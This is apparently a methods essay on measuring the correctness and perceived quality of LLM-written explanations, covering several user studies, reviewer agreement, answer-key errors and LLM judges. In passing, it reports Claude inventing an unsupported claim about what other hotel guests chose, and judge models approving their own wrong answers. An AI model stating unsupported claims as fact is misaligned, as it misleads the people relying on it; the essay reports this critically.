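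For fidelity in the loan-approval domain, the adjusted averages were 4.02 and 3.65, each with a standard error of 0.14. The difference is 0.37, which is about 1.9 times its standard error of √(0.14² + 0.14²) ≈ 0.20.

| | Adjusted difference with the causal view | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking fines, fidelity | +0.31 | 0.28 | 1.1 |
| Parking fines, interpretability | −1.28 | 0.25 | 5.2 |
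| Loan approval, fidelity | +0.37 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| Loan approval, interpretability | −0.04 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

The shortcut treats the adjusted averages as independent, which isn't quite true. But it comes close to the paper's F values when applied to the unadjusted averages. For example, it gives 2.74 for fidelity in the parking-fines case, compared with 2.71 in the paper.

By this test, the loss of interpretability in the parking-fines case is clear, and it would remain significant after any reasonable correction for testing six differences. The gain in fidelity for loan approval is borderline (p is about 0.07), and one result of that size isn't surprising among six tests. The gain in fidelity for pizza delivery is also borderline at best, and the gain for parking fines could easily be due to chance.

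The pizza-delivery results are also the hardest to check, because two of their rows in the paper's table of descriptive statistics repeat the rows for loan approval. The repeated figures match the loan-approval averages for fidelity elsewhere in the paper, so the pizza-delivery rows must be wrong. The paper also reports F(3,44), but its printed effect sizes imply F(3,43), which is correct for 47 people. The correction makes no practical difference.

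These results don't rule out an effect of extra information on fidelity. The unadjusted differences have standard errors of about 0.3, so a true difference would have to be roughly 0.8 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Most effects of a change in prompt are probably smaller than that. The unadjusted gain for parking fines is compatible with a true effect anywhere from a slight loss to a gain of one point.

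The researchers also point out that fidelity rose and interpretability fell in all three domains. For fidelity, this is mild evidence in their favour, since three differences would all be positive one time in eight by chance. The agreement on interpretability is weaker than it looks, because in the loan-approval domain interpretability fell by 0.04 points after adjustment but rose by 0.06 before it.

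### What trust was doing

According to Fahland and colleagues, trust and curiosity moderate the effect of the extra information, meaning that the effect is larger for some people than for others. Their warning about people with little trust is based on this claim. Testing for moderation requires a term for the combination of prompt and trust, so that the effect of the prompt can differ between trusting and distrustful people. A model with only three predictors has no such term, so it estimates a single effect of the prompt for everyone.

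The researchers describe trust as an attitude that people bring with them, but they measured it in each domain after participants had read the explanation. The explanation could therefore have changed participants' trust, which can bias the adjustment.

The published averages are weak evidence that the explanations affected how much trust or curiosity people reported. In the parking-fines case, adjustment lowered group 2's averages and raised group 1's, which is what happens if group 2 reported more trust or curiosity. In the loan-approval case the shifts went the other way, so group 1 must have reported more. Both times, the group that reported more had the explanation that drew on the causal view. If trust were a fixed trait that happened to be more common in one group, the same group should have reported more in both cases. The shifts are at most about a tenth of a point, so this could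 be chance.

If the causal view did make people trust GPT-4 more, adjusting for trust removes part of the effect the researchers were looking for. The trust items are partly about accuracy, so holding trust constant is also a way of holding perceived correctness constant. In the example of the assertive and cautious methods, holding perceived correctness constant made a real effect of style disappear.

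### One explanation per prompt

The researchers ran GPT-4 once for each prompt, so the study used six explanations. Everyone in a group read the same three. With 24 people rating one text and 23 rating another, the average ratings show fairly well how those two texts compare for similar readers. They show much less about how the prompts compare, because GPT-4's explanations can vary in length and correctness each time it receives the same prompt.

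The significance tests allow for chance differences between participants but treat the texts as fixed. The drop in interpretability for parking fines is therefore solid evidence about two particular explanations, but only suggestive evidence about the causal view's general effect. With eight explanations from each prompt and three readers per explanation, the researchers could have estimated the variation between readers and between texts, at least roughly, from about the same number of ratings.

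The small number of texts also rules out a statistical control for correctness. Suppose one parking-fines explanation contained an error and the other didn't. Everyone in one group and nobody in the other would have read the flawed text, so no analysis could separate the effect of the error from the effect of the causal view. To separate them, a study needs both correct and incorrect explanations from the same prompt.

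The domains can't substitute for each other either, because the researchers tested a different addition to a different starting prompt in each. They acknowledge that they combined the two. They added the causal view to the process view alone for loan approval, and to two views for parking fines. The subject, the length of the prompt or chance variation in a single run could explain why interpretability fell in one domain and stayed level in the other.

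Length is a plausible cause of the drop for parking fines. That prompt contained all three views, and GPT-4 may have tried to cover them all. The researchers had asked for the briefest possible explanation when demonstrating their tool, but they left this request out of the experiment so that GPT-4 would write as it does by default. They suggest limiting future explanations to two or three sentences without losing accuracy. Compactness makes up a third of the interpretability score, so shorter explanations might recover some of the lost points.

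An error in the explanation is a less likely cause. A reader who notices a mistake may form a bad impression and mark the text down for other things too, as the crowdworkers' treatment of misplaced texts suggested. But an error should also have lowered fidelity, which rose slightly. Differences in correctness are therefore probably least worrying for the study's one clear result.

### What the review and the reference achieved

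The researchers built the tool, wrote the reference explanations and reviewed GPT-4's output. They were well qualified to review it, since they had created two of the three processes. But they also had a hypothesis about which explanations would do better, and the paper doesn't describe any precaution against this influencing their reviews, such as hiding which prompt an explanation came from. It also doesn't report how much the reviewers agreed with each other or how correct each explanation was.

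The paper reports agreement among 15 judges on the wording of the rating-scale items, by dimension and round, but gives no figures for the correctness of the six short texts. It could have stated in a sentence that the reviewers found all six correct, if they did, so that readers could weigh the ratings accordingly. If the reviewers found minor errors in some texts, readers would need to know which ones.

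The standard for correctness also differs between the domains. The pizza and parking data come from simulations, so the researchers set the true causes of delay. The loan-approval data come from a public record of real applications, so the causal view comes from an algorithm that infers causes from the timing of events. The researchers assume that such methods get the content right. If the algorithm made a mistake, GPT-4 could repeat it, and a reviewer who relied on the same analysis would miss it.

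As with methods A and B, the reference explanation gave participants more similar knowledge but did not make the explanations equally correct. It may have widened the gap in fidelity ratings by exposing errors. A visible reference can also lower the ratings of correct explanations that differ from it. In this study, it could have favoured one side of the comparison if authors with a special interest in causal dependencies wrote references that mention them.

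Fahland and colleagues also argue that the comparison is relative. Both groups read explanations by the same model, so its general weaknesses should affect both equally. This argument holds for weaknesses that don't depend on the prompt. If GPT-4 tends to be vague about numbers, for instance, it will be vague with or without the causal view. But the comparison can't cancel out errors that occur with only one of the prompts, and preventing such errors is a major purpose of the causal view.

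They also suggest that the ratings are themselves some evidence that the output was correct from the participants' point of view. But the ratings are rather low for that purpose. In the parking-fines and loan-approval domains, average fidelity ranged from 3.23 to 4.05 on a scale with a midpoint of 4. Participants may have noticed errors that the reviewers missed, marked down sound explanations for differing from the reference, or simply been sparing with high ratings. A correctness score for each explanation would have helped distinguish these possibilities. Without one, the ratings can't show that the explanations were correct, especially since crowdworkers in other studies missed most factual errors.

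### When extra information works by preventing errors

Better controls would have raised the further question of whether the researchers should hold correctness constant at all. Extra information may lead GPT-4 to choose a better order or more helpful words. It may also lead GPT-4 to leave out a false claim or add a missing cause, which improves the explanation by making it more correct or more complete.

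Suppose the researchers had generated 50 parking-fines explanations from a prompt with the causal view and 50 from a prompt without it. Of the explanations generated without the causal view, 20 wrongly state that the tow truck waits for the fine, compared with 5 of those generated with it. A reviewer discards the flawed explanations, leaving 30 without the causal view and 45 with it. Participants give the two remaining sets the same average rating.

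We can conclude from this that the causal view doesn't improve the wording of correct explanations. It is still useful, because it cut the share of flawed explanations from 40% to 10%. The ratings don't reflect this benefit because the reviewer removed the difference before anyone gave a rating.

The paper's research question is how knowledge of a business process influences the perceived quality of a model's explanations. Read literally, this question is about the total effect, so the researchers should have kept incorrect explanations in the study, for the same reason that the hospital choosing between methods A and B should keep them.

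If the researchers wanted to know what the extra information does apart from correctness, they needed to compare explanations they had shown to be equally correct. They don't choose between the two questions. Their precautions suit the second, but their conclusions about fidelity read more like an answer to the first.

### The researchers' own suggestions

Fahland and colleagues acknowledge limits in how they handled correctness and list four alternatives: asking participants how correct an explanation is and normalising the other ratings by those answers, having another language model judge the explanations, computing precision and recall, and using a panel of experts.

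Asking participants to rate correctness is the easiest option but the least promising, because their ratings depend on how convincing the text is. The soundness items also already covered truthfulness. Normalising could make matters worse if it means dividing the clarity rating by the correctness rating. Suppose two explanations both score 4 for clarity, but participants give the first a 6 for correctness and the second a 3. The normalised scores would be 0.67 and 1.33, so the explanation that participants believe less would appear twice as clear.

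A language model used as a judge can label hundreds of explanations, which would make it practical to generate many from each prompt. But it can have the same weaknesses as the model it is judging, or make other mistakes, as the model that graded reasons on the Spanish medical exam did. Someone would have to check a sample of its labels by hand, and with only six explanations that would take no less work than checking them all.

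Precision and recall are more informative. They require someone to split both the explanation and the reference into separate statements. Precision is the share of the explanation's statements that are right, and recall is the share of the reference's statements that the explanation covers.

A reference for the parking-fines case might contain three statements: filling out the hazardous circumstances takes a long time, the choice of towing company matters, and the tow truck doesn't have to wait for the fine. If an explanation contains the first two but says the truck has to wait, its precision and recall are both two thirds. An explanation that contains only the first statement has a precision of 1 and a recall of one third. Rating both explanations "partly correct" would not show this difference.

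Precision also corresponds to soundness on the researchers' own scale, and recall to completeness, so they could have compared how truthful or complete an explanation was with how truthful or complete people thought it was. If the causal view raised both recall and perceived completeness, readers probably noticed a real improvement, but if it raised only the ratings, something else about the text impressed them.

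Precision and recall still depend on someone judging which statements match and which are true, so they work best with the fourth option, a panel of experts who did not help build the tool. Such a panel could have judged the six explanations without knowing which prompt produced each one, and the paper could have reported every verdict.

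## Expert review of explanations

Expert review gives the researcher labels that don't come from participants. But the labels still depend on how convincing the reviewers find each explanation, what the researcher asks them to check, and how often they make mistakes.

### Choosing reviewers

The right expert depends on what "correct" means in the study. A cardiologist can tell whether an explanation is right about heart disease, but not necessarily whether it is right about a classifier that predicts heart disease.

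*Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of a system's answers to people's questions about automated credit and diabetes predictions. The original answers came from fixed templates. For 20 exchanges, GPT-4o wrote a new answer from the same underlying information (one passage of the paper names GPT-4.1 instead). Nine AI researchers and practitioners and eleven laypeople rated both versions on five-point scales. They had to judge correctness only against the information on the screen and count anything added as incorrect, even if it was plausible. AI researchers are therefore suitable experts for this task, even when the subject is diabetes.

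| | Templates | Language model | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | < 0.01 |
| Laypeople, correctness | 3.59 | 3.79 | 0.42 |
| Experts, coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | < 0.01 |
| Laypeople, coherence | 2.96 | 4.33 | < 0.01 |

Both groups found the model's answers more coherent, plausible and useful than the templates, but the experts found them less correct. According to the abstract, laypeople rated the model's answers as more accurate. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it's safer to say only that laypeople didn't rate the templates as more correct, as the experts did.

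About half of the gap between the experts' ratings of the model and the templates came from explanations of which facts about a person had influenced the prediction most, although these made up only 16% of their ratings. Experts gave the model 2.35 for these and the templates 4.55. The researchers had flipped the axis of a bar chart to make it easier for users to read, and the model sometimes read the bars the wrong way round despite instructions. Laypeople may have noticed some of these errors, since they gave the model 3.29 and the templates 3.91 (p = 0.09). The p-values are probably too small throughout, because the test treats several ratings by one person as if they came from different people.

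Reviewers should also have no stake in the result, unlike Fahland and colleagues and Hosking and colleagues, who reviewed texts from their own experiments.

### Claims, whole explanations and rubrics

A reviewer can label an explanation as a whole or split it into claims and check each one. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) labelled each answer as a whole. Analysts with finance degrees checked 1,200 answers by language models to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance, and had to mark an answer wrong if any part of it was wrong.

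That rule is easy to apply, but it penalises long explanations. Suppose each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right. An explanation with three claims is entirely right 86% of the time (0.95³), and one with ten claims only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A researcher comparing a brief style with a detailed one would find a large difference in correctness, even though the individual claims are equally reliable.

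Labelling each claim avoids this, but a reviewer who checks only claims can miss what the explanation leaves out, as with the desert around Ghanzi. It helps to ask separately whether the claims together support the conclusion.

A rubric settles borderline cases in advance. Without one, reviewers who agree about the facts may still disagree about whether a vague answer is correct. Under the rubric for short factual answers in *Judging the Judges* (2024), "December" is incorrect if the reference answer is "December 20", while "December 20, in Paris" is correct as long as the extra detail isn't wrong. Unnecessary words don't count against an answer, which helps keep style from affecting the verdict. Annotators who lack the knowledge to decide can choose "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect", and the researchers then recheck the answer.

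### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

At least two reviewers should label the explanations independently before discussing any of them. Otherwise nobody can tell how much the labels depend on the reviewer. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 explanations as follows.

| | Reviewer 2 says correct | Reviewer 2 says wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 says correct | 70 | 10 |
| Reviewer 1 says wrong | 10 | 10 |

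They agree on 80 of the 100. But each of them says "correct" 80% of the time, so they would often agree even if they handed out their labels at random. Both would say "correct" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the explanations and "wrong" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, a total of 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement, pₒ, exceeds this chance agreement, pₑ, as a share of the most it could exceed it by:

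κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Here the kappa of 0.375 is a better guide than the 80% raw agreement to how the reviewers handled errors, because they agreed on only 10 of the 30 explanations that at least one of them called wrong.

Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa. *Reliability without Validity*, an audit of 21 language models used as judges, finds a gap of 33 to 41 percentage points across about 541,000 judgments.

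Kappa can be low even when reviewers agree closely, if nearly all the labels are the same. If one reviewer approves all of 59 explanations and another approves 58, they agree on 98.3%. Chance agreement is also 98.3%, so kappa is 0, although the reviewers differed only once. This will happen more often as models make fewer mistakes. Publishing the full table of counts along with kappa lets readers see whether a low value reflects frequent disagreement or nearly uniform labels.

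Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that also works for more than two raters. Among the three experts who rated all 20 of Feustel and colleagues' dialogues, alpha was 0.466 for coherence but only 0.018 for correctness. The low correctness figure may be partly due to a lack of variation, since experts gave most templates a high score. Even so, one expert's correctness score for an explanation is of little use for predicting another expert's. The average of 125 scores can still show a difference between the templates and the model, but a researcher couldn't use these ratings to sort individual explanations into correct and incorrect.

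Agreement doesn't prove that labels are right, either. Two reviewers who overlook the same error agree about it.

Reviewers can settle disputes by discussing them, by asking another expert or by majority vote. In a discussion, someone who has found an error can point it out, but a senior colleague may win the argument without being right. Majority votes work well if reviewers make different mistakes. If three reviewers each mislabel 10% of explanations independently, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But a persuasive error is likely to fool several reviewers at once, so the improvement will be smaller in practice.

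In *No Free Labels*, all three analysts gave the same verdict in 54% of cases. The researchers discarded the 13% that had no majority, or a majority for "not sure". Discarding these cases makes the labels more reliable but leaves answers that are easier to judge. A user study that did the same could overestimate how well participants tell correct explanations from incorrect ones, because the cases that divide experts probably confuse participants too.

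### What label errors do to a rating gap

Suppose half of the explanations in a study are correct, and that participants rate correct ones 6 on average and incorrect ones 4. Reviewers mislabel a share e of both kinds. The explanations labelled correct then average (1 − e) × 6 + e × 4, and those labelled wrong average (1 − e) × 4 + e × 6. The difference between these averages is

(1 − 2e) × (6 − 4)

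so the true gap shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e. With 10% errors, the averages are 5.8 and 4.2, and a gap of 2.0 becomes 1.6. With 25% errors it becomes 1.0. At 50% the labels are no better than coin tosses, and the gap disappears.

Disagreement between reviewers gives a rough estimate of e, the share of explanations that a reviewer mislabels. If two reviewers make errors independently and at the same rate, they disagree on 2e(1 − e) of the explanations. Disagreement on 20% would then mean that each mislabels about 11%. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the true error rate is higher.

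Label errors distort the results more when few explanations are wrong. Suppose 90 of 100 are correct and reviewers again mislabel 10% of each kind. They label 9 correct explanations wrong and catch 9 of the 10 real errors, so half of the 18 explanations labelled wrong are actually correct. These 18 average 5.0 and the rest average just under 6.0, so the gap shrinks from 2.0 to about 1.0. A second check of everything labelled wrong would prevent most of this and take little time, because there are so few to check.

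These calculations assume that label errors are unrelated to the ratings. If reviewers miss mistakes mainly in well-written explanations, which participants also like, the explanations they label as incorrect will mostly be clumsy. The measured gap in ratings may then be larger than the true gap, because it includes an effect of style.

### Physicians' labels for medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) used physicians' labels to test whether laypeople notice inaccurate medical advice. A journal published the study in 2025, but the advice came from GPT-3, which is several generations out of date.

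The researchers took 150 questions, with doctors' answers, from the online health platform HealthTap and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four general physicians from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco then judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate. "Yes" was worth 3 points, "maybe" 2 and "no" 1. The physicians rated completeness separately, so they could call an answer accurate but incomplete. Answers with at least 10 of the 12 possible points counted as high accuracy (56%) and the others as low accuracy (44%).

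An answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" scores 9, so physicians may not have called some of the "low-accuracy" answers wrong at all. The rule for high accuracy is also unclear. Three "yes" verdicts and one "no" total 10, which is enough under the point system, but the paper also says that a high-accuracy answer has no "no" verdicts.

One question asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The HealthTap doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which is treated with a drain. GPT-3 answered that surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Physicians might hesitate over such an answer because they could reasonably call it either wrong or merely doubtful.

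The researchers ran three experiments with 100 laypeople each. Every participant read ten questions with answers, drawn from 30 answers by doctors, 30 high-accuracy GPT-3 answers and 30 low-accuracy ones. In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were correct about half the time. In the second, 96 people who passed screening rated the answers without knowing the source.

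| | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness and satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Tendency to follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The high-accuracy answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' answers on the first three measures, and the low-accuracy answers scored about the same as the doctors'. The tendency to follow the advice did not differ significantly.

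The comparison between high and low accuracy is the most informative about the effect of correctness, because GPT-3 wrote both sets and they were similar in length and readability. Low-accuracy answers were rated only 0.20 points lower on trust and 8 percentage points lower on perceived validity. Label errors might have hidden part of the difference, but probably not much. If a fifth of the answers in each group had the wrong label, the true gap in trust would be 0.20 / 0.6 = 0.33, which is still small. But since "low accuracy" includes doubtful answers, we can't conclude that people overlooked plain falsehoods this often.

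The comparison with doctors is harder to interpret. Participants found the doctors' answers less understandable (3.97, compared with 4.58 for the high-accuracy answers), and some of the doctors' answers read like hasty notes. The reviewing physicians also hadn't checked the doctors' answers when the researchers chose the items, so those answers had no accuracy labels. Finally, participants were only imagining themselves as patients, and real patients might read more carefully.

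In the third experiment, the researchers randomly told people that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. This usually made little difference, but people trusted high-accuracy GPT-3 answers more when they believed a doctor had written them, an effect that did not appear for low-accuracy answers.

### Hiding the source and the condition

The four physicians knew they were judging an AI's answers. To see whether this affected their ratings, Shekar and colleagues asked three of them to rate the HealthTap doctors' answers as well, again with the source disclosed. Six other physicians rated both kinds of answer without being told which was which.

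The blind reviewers' ratings showed no significant difference between GPT-3 and the doctors in accuracy, strength or completeness. The informed reviewers rated GPT-3 significantly lower on all three. The abstract says that experts found the AI's answers more thorough and accurate than the doctors', but neither group's ratings support that.

Knowing the source probably made physicians harsher on the AI. But the two groups were different people, and only three reviewers knew the source. If those three were already sceptical of AI, that could have produced this pattern, whereas general strictness would have lowered their ratings of both sources. They also rated GPT-3's answers before the doctors' answers, so their standards may have changed in between. The researchers could have ruled out these explanations by randomly assigning the source labels shown to physicians, as they did with laypeople.

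The informed physicians supplied the labels for the lay experiments. If they marked down sound answers because an AI had written them, some answers in the low-accuracy group were as good as those in the high-accuracy group. This would make laypeople seem less able to notice errors than they are.

In a study that compares prompts or models, reviewers shouldn't know which one produced an explanation, or which one the researchers expect to do better. Removing names and shuffling the order is easy, but hiding style is harder because anyone can recognise an assertive explanation after reading a few. An assistant could extract the claims and restate them in neutral language before the experts check them. This may introduce mistakes, so someone should compare a sample of the restated claims with the originals.

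### When the answer key is wrong

Researchers often compare the model's final answer with an answer key that experts wrote earlier, instead of having experts check every explanation. These keys can contain many errors, especially for difficult questions.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 difficult questions from subject experts for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of language models. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, later audited the chemistry and biology questions using human reviewers and AI. About 29% had answers that were incorrect or misleading according to published literature, as The Decoder reports in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to verify the answer fully. The benchmark's makers then ran their own check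 and estimated an error rate of 18%. Neither figure is exact, because published papers can be wrong and experts may disagree about what they show, but both are far above the 10% in the example of label errors.

How the questions were chosen probably contributed. A question could enter the benchmark only if leading models got it wrong, and a question with a wrong answer key is very likely to meet that condition, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

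Researchers can run into the same problem when they look for incorrect explanations to use in a user study. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong answer key, and treats every answer that doesn't match the key as incorrect.

| | Model answers 90% correctly | Model answers 98% correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that don't match the key | 100 | 20 |
| Right answers that don't match a wrong key | 45 | 49 |
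| Share of "incorrect" answers that are right | 31% | 71% |

If we assume for simplicity that a model never makes the same mistake as the answer key, most of the better model's explanations in the "incorrect" group would argue for a correct answer. If participants accepted them, the researcher would conclude that people can't spot errors, even though the participants had judged the explanations correctly. Experts therefore need to check every mismatch with the answer key before a study uses it as an example of an error.

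### Dropping, repairing or labelling failures

After the review, the researcher has to decide what to do with the explanations that failed. Dropping them is simple, but it hides any benefit a method gains by preventing errors, as in the tow truck example. It can also make the remaining explanations less comparable.

Suppose methods A and B each explain the same 50 easy and 50 hard questions. Both explain all the easy questions correctly. A also explains 40 of the hard ones correctly, and B explains 10, so their overall accuracies are 90% and 60%. Participants rate a correct explanation 6 if the question is easy and 5 if it's hard, whichever method wrote it.

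| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct explanations of easy questions | 50 | 50 |
| Correct explanations of hard questions | 40 | 10 |
| Share of hard questions after dropping failures | 44% | 17% |
| Average rating after dropping failures | 5.56 | 5.83 |

B now scores 0.27 points higher, although participants like the two methods equally on every kind of question. B scores higher because it failed at the hard questions, which removed its hard-to-follow explanations from the study. To avoid this, the researcher can keep only questions that both methods explained correctly. The comparison is then fair, but we can't use it to draw conclusions about questions that B gets wrong.

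Dropping wrong explanations also works only as well as the review that identifies them. If reviewers mislabel 10% of the correct explanations and 10% of the wrong ones, they will keep 82 of A's explanations, 1 of them wrong, and 58 of B's, 4 of them wrong. The error rates would fall from 10% and 40% to 1% and 7%, which are much closer but still not equal.

Repairing a faulty explanation keeps the question in the study. Krumdick and colleagues repaired reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the MT-Bench benchmark, after finding that 15 of the 40 they examined were wrong or inconsistent. In one, a sign error made the area of a triangle 0 instead of 3, and correcting it meant changing a few numbers and the conclusion. Other errors require a new argument, and the explanation is then partly the reviewer's work. If reviewers rewrite 40% of method B's explanations and 10% of method A's, participants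 will rate the reviewers' style more often under B. An editor could even out the editing by rephrasing some of A's sound explanations to the same extent, but this would move both methods' explanations further from what the models wrote.

Keeping every explanation along with its label is usually the best option. Researchers can then compare the methods both with their errors included and at equal correctness. The main drawback is that participants read false statements, so in a medical study, for instance, researchers should correct these afterwards.

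### Language models as reviewers

Language models can take over much of the labelling, but how well they do it depends heavily on whether they have a correct reference answer.

Krumdick and colleagues had five models judge the answers that their analysts had labelled. Each model judged the answers without a reference, with a reference it had written itself, and with one written by a person. The values below are kappas for agreement between the models and the analysts.

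| | No reference | Model's own reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all questions | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o, questions it had answered wrongly | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, all questions | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

GPT-4o was a poor judge of answers to questions that it couldn't answer itself, and its own reference hardly helped because it was usually wrong. With a human-written reference, the much smaller Qwen model agreed with the analysts more closely than GPT-4o did with its own reference. Current models could answer many more of these questions, but they will presumably still be weakest as judges on questions they can't answer. A study of explanations most needs reliable labels for those questions, because models' explanations also tend to be wrong on them.

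On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, a subtly wrong reference was worse than no reference, with a kappa of 0.21 compared with 0.46. References written by GPT-4o and checked by people worked about as well as human-written ones (0.61 and 0.69, not a significant difference). Experts may therefore save time by checking a model's reference instead of writing a new one.

The figures for human-written references may be somewhat too favorable, because the analysts used the same references to produce their labels. Any mistake in a reference could have misled the analysts and the models in the same way. The models were also more likely to approve a wrong answer if they had written it themselves, so the reviewing model should differ from the one that wrote the explanations.

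Agreement also depends on the material. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a model's grades for factual questions matched those of a human annotator 98% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of question. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), automatic grades for answers in a Polish legal qualification exam differed substantially from those of experienced examiners. Checking whether an answer contains the right name is much easier than judging a legal argument. Most explanations are between these two in difficulty, so researchers can't assume that an agreement figure from another study applies to their own.

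Agreement with people about perceived quality also doesn't show that a model can check facts. In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, a Mistral model and people rate explanations of a flower classifier on how understandable, satisfying, complete, useful and trustworthy they were. They concluded that the models could assess explanations on such scales but weren't ready to replace people. A model that predicted participants' ratings perfectly would reproduce their tendency to miss errors.

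If experts label a sample, the researcher can correct for the model's mistakes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate for this reason. In a simple version, suppose a judge approves 95% of correct explanations and 20% of incorrect ones. It will then approve 87.5% of method A's explanations (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1) and 65% of method B's (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.4), so the gap in correctness looks like 22.5 percentage points instead of 30. The true share of correct explanations is

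(share approved − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20)

which gives 90% and 60% again. This corrects the totals but not the labels of individual explanations. It also requires error rates that hold for both methods. If the judge is more easily fooled by A's style, the experts need to label a sample from each method and estimate the rates separately.

Researchers should also say which labels came from people. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) has human labels for 15 of the 54 groups of files in one of its benchmarks. A model labelled the other 39, after the researchers had tuned it until its scores were within 0.3 of the human ones on average. They acknowledge that this is an example of the practice their paper argues against, and say the alternative was to have no benchmark.

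In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) combined a model's review with human checks. Their 529 participants chose a hotel or an instant coffee from four recommendations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the explanations during the experiment. Some mentioned only the participant's preferences. Others also named a sustainability feature plainly, described its benefits or said that other customers had chosen the item because of it.

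Because the explanations didn't exist beforehand, the researchers could review them only after participants had read them. They used GPT-5.2, a model from a different company, to check whether the product's verified attribute supported the sustainability claim in each of 790 explanations. It found support in 99.2%. The six exceptions overstated the attribute, such as by changing "recyclable packaging" to packaging that will be recycled. The researchers kept all six in the analysis because none contradicted the facts.

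Two researchers then checked 59 explanations without seeing GPT-5.2's verdicts or the condition labels. They agreed with each other on 98.3% of the explanations. One agreed with GPT-5.2 on 98.3% and the other on 100%. They reported raw agreement instead of kappa because nearly all the explanations received the same verdict.

The review was careful but covered only the sustainability claims. In the condition about other customers, Claude was instructed to give "a concrete behavioral observation about what similar guests actually did", but the prompt contained no information about other guests. Claude wrote, for example, that many guests booking in the area had chosen a hotel for its Green Key certificate. The explanation passed because the hotel did have the certificate, although nothing supported the claim about the guests.

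The 130 people in that condition each saw two such explanations, which makes about 260 of the 790. If the reviewers had also checked the claims about other customers, the share of supported explanations would have been about two thirds. The experiment still shows that these claims affect choices, since 67% of people in this condition chose a sustainable item, compared with 54% of those who saw the feature named plainly. But the explanations behind this increase contained an unsupported claim, so we can't tell from it how well true statements about other customers would have worked.

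## Showing participants a reference explanation

Researchers can use expert labels to identify which explanations are wrong, but participants don't see those labels. A reference explanation gives participants something to check the explanations against, as in the business-process study.

### More noticed errors and wider gaps

A reference lets people without domain knowledge notice more errors, but it doesn't make the explanations equally correct, so it can widen the gap in ratings between two methods. Suppose again that method A is wrong 10% of the time and method B 40%. Participants rate an explanation 4 if they notice an error and 6 otherwise, and they notice 20% of errors without a reference and 80% with one. The reference then widens the gap in mean ratings from 0.12 to 0.48 points.

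| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong explanations | 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Errors noticed without a reference | 2 | 8 |
| Average rating without a reference | 5.96 | 5.84 |
| Errors noticed with a reference | 8 | 32 |
| Average rating with a reference | 5.84 | 5.36 |

Showing participants the reference increases the gap from 0.12 to 0.48 points, and none of the gap is due to style. A researcher who added the reference to remove the influence of correctness would have quadrupled that influence instead.

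The result is different if expert review has already made the methods equally correct. If the researcher keeps only correct explanations, both methods average 6.00 with or without the reference. If 10% of each method's explanations are wrong, both average 5.96 without the reference and 5.84 with it.

Even when two methods are equally correct, a reference can be useful because it can help raters notice errors that style would otherwise hide. In the earlier example, both methods were wrong 20 times in 100, but raters missed more of the assertive method's errors, so it averaged 5.9 and the cautious method averaged 5.7. If a reference helped raters notice 18 of each method's 20 errors, both averages would be 5.64. In a real study, any remaining gap would have to come from something else, such as a preference for one way of writing.

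### A different question

Showing participants a reference explanation changes what their ratings measure, from how good an explanation seems to someone who may not know the answer to how good it seems compared with a known answer.

People who ask a language model for an explanation usually don't know the answer, so Palod and colleagues chose participants who mostly couldn't verify the answers. Showing them a reference explanation would have removed much of the false trust the researchers wanted to measure.

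Showing participants a reference explanation can also affect their ratings of qualities other than correctness. Someone who has just read why parking fines take so long will find a second explanation easier to follow, and may rate a muddled one as clear. Helpfulness ratings become partly hypothetical, because participants have to imagine how much the explanation would have helped if they hadn't already known the answer.

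The two questions can get different answers, at least for news summaries. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), crowdworkers scored summaries from 12 systems on a scale of 1 to 5. In one version they judged how well a summary covered the article's important information, and in another how similar its content was to a reference summary. The systems' average scores in these two versions had a correlation of −0.25. With only 12 systems, this is compatible with no relationship, but it is far from the strong positive correlation we would expect if both versions measured the same quality.

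The researchers also tested GPT-3 alongside three other systems. GPT-3 had the highest average score of the four without the reference (3.76) and the lowest with it (2.74). When crowdworkers judged the reference summaries against the article, the summaries averaged 2.94, lower than all four systems scored without the reference.

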